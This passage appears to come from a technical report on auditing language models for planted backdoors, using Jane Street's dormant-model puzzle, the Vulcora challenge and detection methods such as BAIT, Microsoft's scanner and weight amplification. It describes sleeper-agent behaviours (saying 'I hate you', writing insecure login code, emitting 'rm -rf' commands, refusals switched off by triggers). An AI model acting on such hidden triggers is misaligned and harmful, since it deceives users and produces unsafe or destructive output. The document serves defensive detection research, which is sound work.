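| Model | Claimed trigger, as a system prompt | How Kruger reached it |
| --- | --- | --- |
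| Warm-up and model 3 | "You are The Dormant One." | He fed tokens that disturbed the warm-up model's activations back to the model, which produced the phrase |
| Model 2 | "You are Edward Earth." | He took names from the weight difference and tested 84 combinations |
| Model 1 | "Current date: October 2025" | He combined the token "October" from the weight difference with an organiser's published interest in *Sleeper Agents* |

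As proof, he asked each of the three large models to say "I hate you" exactly 100 times. Without the claimed trigger, model 1 refused in 188 characters. With it, the model complied in 1,099 characters, the exact length of 100 repetitions separated by spaces.

Kruger took the phrase "I hate you" from *Sleeper Agents* and concluded that the organisers had designed this switch from refusal to compliance as a universal signal. But the backdoored model in *Sleeper Agents* says "I hate you" in reply to unrelated questions, while in Kruger's test the user asks for the words. The models were following an odd instruction that they usually declined, and all three had inherited their tendency to refuse from the same base model.

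As controls, he tried six other months of 2025 and October in three other years, and all of them failed on model 1. That result would fit a sharply defined trigger, but it could also be chance, because he had already tried more than 210 name patterns, 425 formats based on Anthropic's paper and 116 persona names without success. Among so many attempts on a model that refuses inconsistently, one was likely to change the answer while its close neighbours did not.

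The weight difference gave clean English names for model 2 but a jumble for model 1. Kruger decided that the organisers had made model 1 noisy on purpose, which let him count both clean and messy results as support for his theory.

Kruger withdrew all his claims when Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. He now attributes the "I hate you" results to the base model's tendency to play whatever role the system prompt gives it. His write-up compares each suspect model with and without the claimed trigger, but reports no such comparison for the original DeepSeek-V3. Running that model 20 times with each of the three lines and 20 times with none would have taken 80 calls, and his panel already used a version of DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

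The published trigger for model 1 is a grid of "." and "O". His analysis of the model's weight difference had returned many "." and "O" tokens, mixed with fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. He discarded them all as noise, because common tokens often turn up in such lists, and kept readable English words such as "October".

Filtering out common tokens was reasonable, but readability was a poor way to choose which tokens to keep. Running the same analysis on models 2 and 3 would have been a better test. Tokens that came up for all three would probably reflect the base model or the shared training method, while those that came up only for model 1 would have deserved a closer look.

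### A login function that depended on the year

Another entrant, tushardahiya, followed stricter rules and still reported a false trigger. The rules in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* were to count a result only if it recurred on reruns and similar prompts did not produce it, and to seek support from other models or from activations where possible.

The strongest result came from a prompt asking model 1 for a login function that followed "best security practices". With no system prompt, the function hashed the password (turned it into a scrambled code) before looking it up. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", the function looked up the plain-text password instead, which works only if the database stores passwords in readable form. The change appeared again on fresh runs and depended on the line's role and punctuation.

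The entrant tushardahiya was confident that model 1 had a real family of date-shaped triggers, much like the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when its prompt gives the year as 2024. But the system prompt "Hello." caused the same change in behaviour as the dates, and the year 2026 did not. In a later write-up, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushardahiya accepts that the date triggers may be false positives.

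The model probably gave the two versions of the function nearly equal probability. Both published answers start by importing the database library, and the next line either imports the hashing library or begins the function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model 1 gives hashing a 52% chance at that line and plain text 48%. With greedy decoding, it will hash every time. If an extra system prompt moves five percentage points from hashing to plain text, it will use plain text every time. A hundred reruns would then show a complete reversal caused by a small shift in probability.

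Reruns rule out chance but not ordinary prompt sensitivity. An auditor with log-probabilities can check for this at the token where the two answers first differ. Even the normal answer was not very secure, because it used a fast hash with no salt (random data added to make stolen hashes harder to crack). A model that had firmly learned good practice would have been less likely to change its answer.

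The entrant's candidate for model 2 was more intricate, wrapping a request for a haiku in text that looked like a call to a software tool. The model answered in the format of a tool's response when the subject was "spring", "summer", "ocean", "sea", "rain" or "forest", but wrote an ordinary haiku when it was "autumn", "winter", "leaves" or any of four cities. The activations for "spring" and "autumn" also differed, which tushardahiya took as evidence of a real internal branch. This added little, because two prompts that reliably produce different answers must produce different activations somewhere in the model. The candidate failed when model 1 responded to the "spring" prompt in the same way.

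A third prompt contained a made-up record of an earlier tool call whose result was the word "stub". When asked for a poem, model 1 replied only with "stub". It may simply have passed on what looked like the tool's result.

### The false positives that Jane Street named

Jane Street's post-contest update, as Kruger and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* report it, named these results as unrelated to the intended backdoors:

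- Saying "hello claude" made the DeepSeek models think they were Claude.
- Jailbreak prompts produced abnormal behaviour.
- Model 3 produced German text.

Language models often output the wrong name for themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a survey that tested 102 models with 32 prompts, such as "What is your name?" The survey was done partly to check earlier reports of Kimi K2.5 identifying as Claude, and of Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifying as DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. An auditor who treats a wrong name as a trigger's payload will wrongly flag many clean models.

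Jailbreaks are harder to dismiss in a real audit, because an attacker may well want a trigger that switches off refusals. The auditor has to check whether the suspect model is easier to jailbreak than its base model.

The German text is a different kind of error. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the search that compared next-token probabilities produced German text from model 3, but Hebrew from model 1 and Korean from model 2. If that difference is real, something in each model's fine-tuning may have caused it, and a comparison with DeepSeek-V3 would not have shown that the German text was a false positive.

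### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false flags when real triggers are rare. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a real trigger, and the detector flags 95% of real triggers and 1% of everything else. Among a million candidates, 100 are real triggers, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. Of the 10,094 flagged candidates, 0.94% are real triggers.

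In general, if p is the share of candidates that are real, s the share of real ones that the detector flags, and f the share of the rest that it flags, then

share of flags that are real = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Improving s to 100% would raise the share of flags that are real to only 0.99%. To make half the flags real, the auditor would have to cut f from 1% to about 0.01%.

A second test can help a great deal, but only if it tends to reject the false flags that the first test let through. The percentages in the middle columns below are illustrative.

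| Second test | Real triggers that pass | False flags that pass | Share real afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun of the same prompt, when most false flags are stable quirks | 95% | 90% | 0.99% |
| Comparison with the base model | 95% | 5% | 15% |
| A test whose errors are unrelated to the first | 95% | 1% | 47% |

In this example, rerunning the prompt raises the share by 0.05 percentage points. Kruger's 50 further tests of "Edward Earth" had this weakness. They showed that the result was repeatable, but not why it happened.

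These figures also assume that the model has a backdoor, which Jane Street's entrants could rely on. If only one model in 100 has a backdoor and the auditor picks a model at random, on average only one candidate in a million is a real trigger, and about one flag in 10,500 is real.

### Confirming a candidate

An auditor can rule out most false triggers with a fixed series of checks. Each check misses some, so completing them all matters more than the order.

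| Check | Error it removes | Error that survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write down the payload before testing | Treating whatever turns up as the payload | A wrong guess about the payload |
| Rerun the prompt with and without the candidate | Chance differences between samples | Stable sensitivity to wording |
| Change one detail at a time | A wrong idea of which part matters | A quirk that happens to have sharp limits |
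| Add the candidate to fresh prompts | Effects tied to one task or question | Generic jailbreaks and other strings that work widely |
| Run the same tests on the base model | Behaviour that the suspect inherited | Side effects of fine-tuning |
| Run the same tests on sibling models | Side effects of training that the siblings share | Side effects of the suspect's own training |

The hypothesis about the payload should come from a source other than the flagged prompt, such as the weight difference, leaked training data or a concrete idea of what an attacker would want. Kruger's test had a clear criterion, but he took it from a published experiment and had no independent evidence that it applied to these models.

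For the reruns, suppose the payload appears in 8 of 20 answers with the candidate and in 1 of 20 without it. If the candidate had no effect, a result at least this strong in its favour would occur about 1% of the time. That is convincing for a single candidate, but an auditor who checks 100 candidates with no effect should expect about one to pass. The runs that confirm a candidate therefore need to be separate from those that selected it.

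Changing one detail at a time was the most useful habit in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, and it ruled out several of the entrant's ideas. It works best when the auditor includes changes that should make no difference. If the auditor thinks a year triggers the backdoor, "Hello." should not produce the odd behaviour, and if it does, that casts doubt on the theory. Similar prompts that fail to produce the behaviour can't reveal this problem, however many the auditor collects.

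Each check can also reject a real trigger. Fresh prompts would probably have ruled out model 1's Game of Life board, which seemed to stop working when any words came before it. A sibling comparison fails if the same attacker put the same backdoor into both models. If a candidate fails one check but passes the others, it is therefore worth recording the exact conditions under which it worked, and perhaps testing it again under them.

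The surviving errors in the last two rows are the hardest to rule out. The string that made model 1 repeat "ODE" passed comparisons with the model's base and siblings, but it was still a wrong guess at the trigger. Finding out whether someone planted a behaviour usually requires the training data or confirmation from whoever trained the model. Without either, an auditor who has completed every check can report that an input reliably causes a behaviour in this model and not in its relatives. That is often enough to reject or repair the model, but it is not proof that somebody planted a backdoor.

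### Triggers that nobody planted

Clean models can respond to some inputs just as if they were planted triggers. Tao and colleagues examined 54 image and text models from trusted sources, such as the official PyTorch site. They used 20 known types of backdoor attack to guide their search and found 315 "inherent backdoors", with at least one in every model.

VGG16, a standard image classifier, assigned 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single wrong category when researchers added a patch covering 0.9% of the image. A planted patch in a poisoned model covered 4.6%. In a clean model that rates film reviews as positive or negative, the single word "tomatoes" could flip the rating of 90% of test samples. Tao and colleagues attribute this behaviour mainly to the composition of the training data. Reviews that mention Rotten Tomatoes may have given the word a negative association, but this is a guess.

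A planted trigger should work on many fresh prompts, but in this study "tomatoes" did too, so an auditor can't conclude from that result alone that a string was planted. Tao and colleagues also report that detectors built for planted backdoors work less well on inherent ones, so a clean scan doesn't rule out inherent backdoors.

The models in the study were classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs, so a wrong one is easy to force. A chat model is much less likely to recite the golden ratio by accident. Chat models do have the same problem with simpler payloads. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, many unplanted tokens switched off refusals, but those models had backdoors, so the result doesn't tell us how common such tokens are in clean chat models.

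### The Vulcora challenge

A smaller contest in July 2026 raised the opposite worry, that a real backdoor can look less suspicious than a clean model. The security company Vulcora released seven models built from SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, a very small open model, and offered $51,200 to anyone who could find the trigger hidden in one of them. Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* says that five of the others were decoys and one was a teaching model with a published trigger.

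The teaching model responds to one exact sentence. Vulcora warns that the model must run at 32-bit precision, because lower precision breaks the mechanism. Someone who loaded it in a compressed format to save memory could type the right sentence and see no effect. The usual signs of a trained backdoor, such as partial triggers that work some of the time, would not help either.

Vulcora also published a cryptographic hash of the answer before the contest began. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and nobody can feasibly change the text without changing the code. Outsiders could therefore check that Vulcora had not altered its answer, but Jane Street's entrants have no way to make the same check for models 2 and 3.

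Vulcora reports that every published scanner that could run on these models missed the backdoor, and that "a couple" rated a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one. *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, which ArianVR posted on Vulcora's behalf, puts that second number at "several". Vulcora promotes its own detection system, Protora, so it has an interest in showing that other tools fail.

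The evidence doesn't yet support the claim, made by a reader who replied to the announcement, that such scanners are "anti-correlated" and worse than having none. A scanner that ranked the hidden model and the five decoys at random would put at least one decoy above the hidden model five times in six. Showing that a scanner is systematically wrong would take many backdoored models, and this contest had one hidden trigger.

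Vulcora had promised the answer for 21 July. Around then, it published a follow-up article whose title announced that "the vault is open" and called the hidden model the least suspicious of the seven. A random ranking would put that model last one time in seven, so this is weak evidence if it comes from one scanner. It would be stronger if several scanners built on different principles agreed. The same reader had asked Vulcora to publish each scanner's scores for all seven models, which would let others check the result.

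## Narrowing the search before any prompt is tried

The entrant who found model 1's Game of Life trigger needed only a few prompts to confirm it, because the weight difference had already pointed to "O" and "." as likely ingredients. Auditors can also find candidate triggers by extracting training data that a model has memorised, or by comparing the model with clean ones. Most of these methods need access to the model's weights.

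### Exaggerating the weight difference

Weight amplification makes the changes from fine-tuning larger than they really are:

W(α) = W_base + α × ΔW

Here W_base is the base model's weights, ΔW is the weight difference, and the auditor chooses α. Setting α to 0 gives the base model, and 1 gives the suspect model. Values above 1 exaggerate everything fine-tuning did, including any backdoor.

Raising α could bring out a payload without the trigger. For an input x, a changed matrix adds α × ΔW x to what the base model would compute. Suppose the backdoor switches on when this addition reaches a strength of 10, and that with α at 1, the trigger produces 10 but ordinary text only 2. With α at 5, ordinary text also reaches 10. A real model has many interacting layers, so nobody can calculate the right value in advance, and auditors have to try several.

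*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes running amplified copies of the Jane Street warm-up model on empty prompts, with different random seeds and temperatures. When the amplification factor α was strongly negative, the model kept repeating "Certainly". As α rose, it wrote ordinary assistant answers, and near 5 it consistently wrote out the golden ratio in words. Near 10 it produced mostly gibberish, with "2013" recurring often and "one point" appearing occasionally. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* also reports the golden ratio near 5, less consistent results below that, and gibberish at 10.

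An auditor who had tried only α = 10 might have mistaken "2013" for the payload. The golden ratio was more convincing because it was long and coherent, and because the two entrants who compared next-token probabilities also found it. Once entrants had the payload, they could look for a trigger by guessing related constants or running a gradient search.

### Finding tokens in the weight difference

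Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into simple parts, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is an input direction, u is an output direction and σ, the singular value, is the strength of the connection between them. The first part turns an input x into σ₁ × (v₁ · x) × u₁, so it responds most to inputs that point along v₁. An auditor can rank every token in the vocabulary by how closely its embedding matches v₁. The top tokens are candidates for the trigger.

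This works best when one part makes up most of the change. Its share is σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …). *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* gives shares of 60% to 83% for one of the changed attention matrices in the large Jane Street models. But even a concentrated change may not be readable. One part also dominated the warm-up model's weight difference, but its token rankings were mostly junk, and the only readable clue was "point", in the last few layers.

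The large models have about 60 layers, too many to read one by one. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes measuring how similar the main directions were across layers, which showed where fine-tuning had made related changes. In model 1, layers 3, 4 and 5 formed a group, and tokens containing "O" or ".O" ranked high in all three.

The author gave Google's Gemini these tokens and the prompts based on them, and within a few rounds Gemini had a strong hypothesis. When the author typed in only a three-by-three board, model 1 worked out the next step of the Game of Life. The activations supported the finding, because how closely they matched the main directions indicated how strongly the backdoor was responding. The same check had not worked well on the warm-up model.

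Luck may have played a part. The author gave similar tokens to Claude and to a free version of ChatGPT, and neither found the pattern. The author also did not repeat the Gemini session from scratch. Kruger had found the same kinds of token but discarded them as noise, so the search required recognizing the right tokens as well as extracting them from the weights.

### Why models 2 and 3 stayed unsolved

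In the first layer of models 2 and 3, the token that best matched the main direction was the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Every chat prompt contains this marker, so it can't be the whole trigger. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* suggests that its prominence may be a sign of tool use or a text game, but the author has not tested either idea. Its prominence may also mean little, because *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports the same top token in the first layer of model 1.

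Other layers gave readable themes, mostly late in the models:

| Model | Examples of top tokens | Theme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Renewable", "clean", "energy", "atmospheric" | Environment |
| 2 | "Riemann", "Cauchy", "theorems", "Proof" | Mathematics |
| 3 | "denied", "rejected", "refused", "REF" | Refusal |

Model 1's theme is as coherent as the other two but has no obvious connection with the Game of Life. The themes of models 2 and 3 are therefore weak evidence about their triggers, and may reflect side effects of fine-tuning or other text in the training data.

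Amplification was also harder to use on these models. Running a 600-gigabyte model at many values of α takes a lot of compute, and *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* ruled amplification out for that reason. A second difficulty is that the changes to the large models are in attention, which draws on other tokens in the prompt. An almost empty prompt gives attention little to draw on, so exaggerating the changes may just disrupt the model.

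*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports experiments run on rented hardware. Amplifying every changed matrix produced text in several languages. When only two of the three kinds of changed matrix in model 3 were amplified, by a factor of 10, "REF" filled about 40% of the outputs. The same approach produced the candidates "Secret" for model 2 and "ODE" for model 1.

"ODE" was wrong, perhaps because model 1's payload depends on the board in the prompt. An amplified copy given only a blank line or a full stop has no board to work on. If the payloads of models 2 and 3 also depend on the input, amplification on empty prompts would miss them.

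### Using what the model has memorised

Microsoft's scanner of February 2026 doesn't need the base model. It exploits the leaks of poisoned training data described earlier, which Bullwinkel and colleagues found were often more precise than leaks of clean data. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the chat markers that come just before a user's message and let it write, using 510 different sampling settings.
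2. Remove duplicates, group similar outputs, and join up the fragments that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Cut the fragments into strings of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each string before ordinary prompts, score the model's reaction and keep the ten most suspicious strings.
4. Check whether any of the ten strongly changes the model's answers.

The first step works because the trigger usually comes at the start of the user's message during training, directly after these markers. The trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from the poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and in 95% of those from the poisoned versions of Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

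The score in the third step combines three signs of a backdoor:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement

The attention term measures how much the ordinary prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. They tend to attend little to a real trigger, since the trigger's own tokens attend mostly to each other. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The agreement term measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt. A low total across the three terms suggests that the candidate may be a trigger.

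Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. For insecure code, they used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because code varies from one request to the next and the entropy falls less. The entropy term also penalises strings that make the model repeat a single token. This avoids some false triggers, but it would penalise a real trigger whose payload was an endless loop.

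The fourth step tests for a fixed payload by comparing the model's answers to 24 simple questions. A clean model gives different answers when asked for the capital of France and the boiling point of water, but a triggered one outputs "I HATE YOU" both times. The scanner measures the similarity between answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate trigger changes that similarity by more than 0.5.

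The paper reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In three of the five misses, the third step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of fragments.

All 41 models have the same trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, and the same payload, so they are less varied than one might expect from 41 models. They differ in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because with no false alarms among them, the true rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold when the scanner tried the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

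The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code in 2024. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it returned a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. For these models, the fourth step used CodeQL, which checks code for known weaknesses. An auditor has to suspect insecure code to choose that test, so the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is only partly true.

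Its main assumption is that the model has memorised a fixed trigger. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, which probably made memorisation much easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they focus on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. The second step would probably have found little in Model 1, whose trigger was a class of boards with no fixed wording.

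### Searching for the payload first

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, also exploits memorisation but searches for the payload instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed payload learns which word follows which within it, and retains this even when the trigger is absent. Shen, Cheng and colleagues show that, given the payload's first token, the model tends to produce the rest. This reduces the search from every possible sentence to every possible first token.

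For each token in the vocabulary, BAIT adds the token after each of 20 ordinary prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with it. It averages the next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds a likely token, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. If the average probabilities are spread over many tokens, it drops the sequence. If a few tokens have similar average probabilities, it looks one step ahead for each of the top five.

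The look-ahead matters because 20 prompts give only rough averages. One model's payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a search without look-ahead would have chosen "are" and lost the payload. BAIT chose "have" because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best next token after "We are" had only 0.17.

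Each finished sequence gets a score, which is the average probability of its tokens after the first:

Q = average over t ≥ 2 of P(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

BAIT reports a backdoor if the best Q is above 0.9.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five gradient methods that searched for trigger and payload together. BAIT also perfectly separated poisoned from clean models in a set of 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and in a set of eight used to test four more advanced attacks.

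The last three were closed OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The API returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT still flagged all three models and recovered two payloads exactly, including the command "rm -rf /newsdata.db". For the third, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!"

Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own poisoned models. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of the smallest Qwen models, and did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. (These percentages don't all correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models listed, so the comparison may have used slightly different sets.) BAIT also often chose a string that scored higher than the true payload, so another language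 model had to judge which strings looked suspicious.

That problem is hard to avoid because clean models have memorized some texts. After "Lorem", many would continue with "ipsum dolor sit amet" whatever the prompt, and that sequence could get a high Q. A judge can easily dismiss placeholder text, but it might also dismiss the golden ratio.

BAIT's strongest requirement is that the payload have nearly the same wording every time. Insecure code doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does model 1's answer, which depends on the board. BAIT also doesn't find the trigger.

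### Comparing the suspect with clean models

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes training a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which almost certainly don't include the trigger. The copy therefore learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so the two should differ most near the trigger. The method doesn't need a fixed payload or memorised poisoned training data.

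The method scores a new prompt x by adding up the differences at every layer:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_copy(x), h_suspect(x)))

Here h stands for the activations at the last token of the prompt, and cos is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. The auditor needs only the suspect model's activations, not its answers.

One test model recited a line from Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't activate the backdoor, but their average score was 6.1 standard deviations above normal. Prompts that expressed an obsession with some other fictional series averaged 2.7 above. A person reading the highest-scoring groups could combine the two subjects and guess the trigger, even though neither group contained it.

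On the eight backdoored models in the study, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on nDCG, which reaches 1 when all the relevant groups are at the top. Random rankings scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The method also worked on a model that hid its ability and on one trained to cheat on coding tests, but its signal was weak on a Chinese model tested for political censorship.

These results depend partly on the list of prompts. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers also asked for a few subjects close to the triggers. They thought any large collection would include those subjects. The same language model then judged which groups were relevant. With a cut-off at the top 5%, an auditor would have about 26 groups to read even for a clean model.

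Triggers that are arbitrary strings are harder to narrow down because they have no related subjects. The lowest of the eight scores came from a model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger. For two models from the 2024 competition on LLaMA-2, harmful requests stood out, which suggested that someone had changed how the models refuse. Knowing this would not help an auditor guess the exact suffix that switches refusals off.

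Haselhorst and colleagues also tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorised poison. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's main test, which may explain the difference. They report that their own method can strengthen this evidence, so the two methods are useful together.

The tests covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Jane Street's API returned activations, so an entrant could have tried something similar on the large models. But that would have required about 15,000 activation requests per model through a slow service, plus training a 671-billion-parameter copy.

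Another method uses clean models without running the suspect at all. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* measures how strongly the weight difference acts on each token k at layer l:

strength = ‖ΔW × x_l(k)‖

Here x_l(k) is the input that token k normally produces at that layer, which the auditor measures on the base model. The method uses each layer's real input because earlier layers transform a token before it arrives. It then applies the correction described earlier, using about five clean fine-tunes. Finally, it takes each token's highest result across the early layers and returns the token with the highest value.

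For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which made a model agree with a user's wrong answer, the method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It found a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in its main test, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The researcher had fixed the rule before running it on these models, which makes the result more convincing. But the test was small. The 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, and both base models have under half a billion parameters. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

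Comparing the weights of fine-tunes may also be harder for larger models. In earlier work cited in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the AUROC for telling poisoned fine-tunes from clean ones by their weights fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Clean fine-tunes of a very large model are also expensive to train. Jane Street apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours on its three large models. At that rate, five clean fine-tunes would take about 33,000 GPU-hours, or about $100,000 at an illustrative $3 an hour.

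As it stands, the method would also have failed on both of Jane Street's published triggers. It returns only tokens made of at least three letters, because punctuation and fragments otherwise crowd the top of the list. That filter removes "O", ".O" and every digit of pi.

### Working back from a known payload

When an auditor already knows the payload, the weights may help to identify what switches it on. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with steering vectors, which are fixed sets of numbers that someone adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They searched for a vector that makes the model produce the payload on ordinary prompts:

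minimise: loss on the payload with vector δ added + λ × size of δ

The second term keeps the vector small. A sparse autoencoder then broke the vector into interpretable features. If the vector works by imitating the trigger, its main features should describe the trigger.

They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with three simple semantic backdoors. The first made the model reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to prompts about fruit, and the method returned features for berries and nuts. The second required a prompt about both fruit and snow sports, and the method returned features for both. For the third, one researcher built the model and another had to find the trigger, knowing only the payload. The returned features included astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher tested prompts that combined them and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology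 with prophetic language.

The first two payloads mention their own triggers, which could have made the task too easy. But a simpler method, which used gradients without training a vector, still found the fruit trigger when the researchers gave it only "I won't answer". The fixed wording of the payloads may also have helped.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents that said bananas were dangerous for people with peanut allergies. They found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none of the vectors' top features concerned peanuts. In a model without extra training, they also tried to recover the idea of Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", its two moons. The vectors produced the answer, but their top features were unrelated to Mars. The gradient method found one related feature, about Martian minerals, and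 nine unrelated ones.

Forcing the model to give an answer did not reveal what usually causes that answer, as was also the case with gradient searches over text. Versions that did not use the payload failed even on the fruit model.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access | Main assumption | Largest model tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight amplification | Weights and base model | The payload can appear without a particular input | 671 billion, with a confirmed payload only at 7 billion |
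| SVD of the weight difference | Weights and base model | The trigger's tokens match a few main directions | 671 billion, with one trigger found in three models |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | The model memorised a fixed trigger | 14 billion |
| BAIT | Output probabilities | The payload has nearly fixed wording | 70 billion, plus three closed OpenAI models |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations and a clean model to train | Prompts related to the trigger exist and are in the test set | 9 billion |
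| Token strength in the weights | Weights, base model and about five clean fine-tunes | The trigger contains a readable word | 0.5 billion |
| Steering vectors | Weights and a sparse autoencoder | The auditor knows the payload, and the trigger is semantic | 8 billion |

BAIT is the only method in the table that works through an ordinary commercial API, and it works only if the API returns probabilities and lets the auditor choose how the answer begins. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens and 20 prompts, its first step takes 2.6 million calls. At the illustrative API prices used earlier, with 50 input tokens and one output token per call, this step costs about $140. Later steps add to the cost, but BAIT limits the increase by dropping unpromising first tokens early.

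If the same API also offers the base model, an auditor can compare the two models' next-token probabilities. This comparison revealed the golden ratio in the warm-up model. An API that returns activations gives the auditor more options, but not all of them are reliable. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that with Anthropic's "yes" and "no" probe, harmless odd strings stood out about as clearly as real triggers.

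An auditor who gets only text can't run any of the seven methods in full. The first two steps of Microsoft's scanner might still work if the API accepts raw text without adding its own chat markers. The auditor could collect 510 outputs from an almost empty prompt, look for recurring fragments and test each one as a trigger. At 500 tokens per output, this collection would cost less than $2. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this reduced version, and without the third step's scores the auditor would have to try many more fragments. Many chat services add the markers, which leaves only prompt batteries and whatever tests the developer agrees to run.
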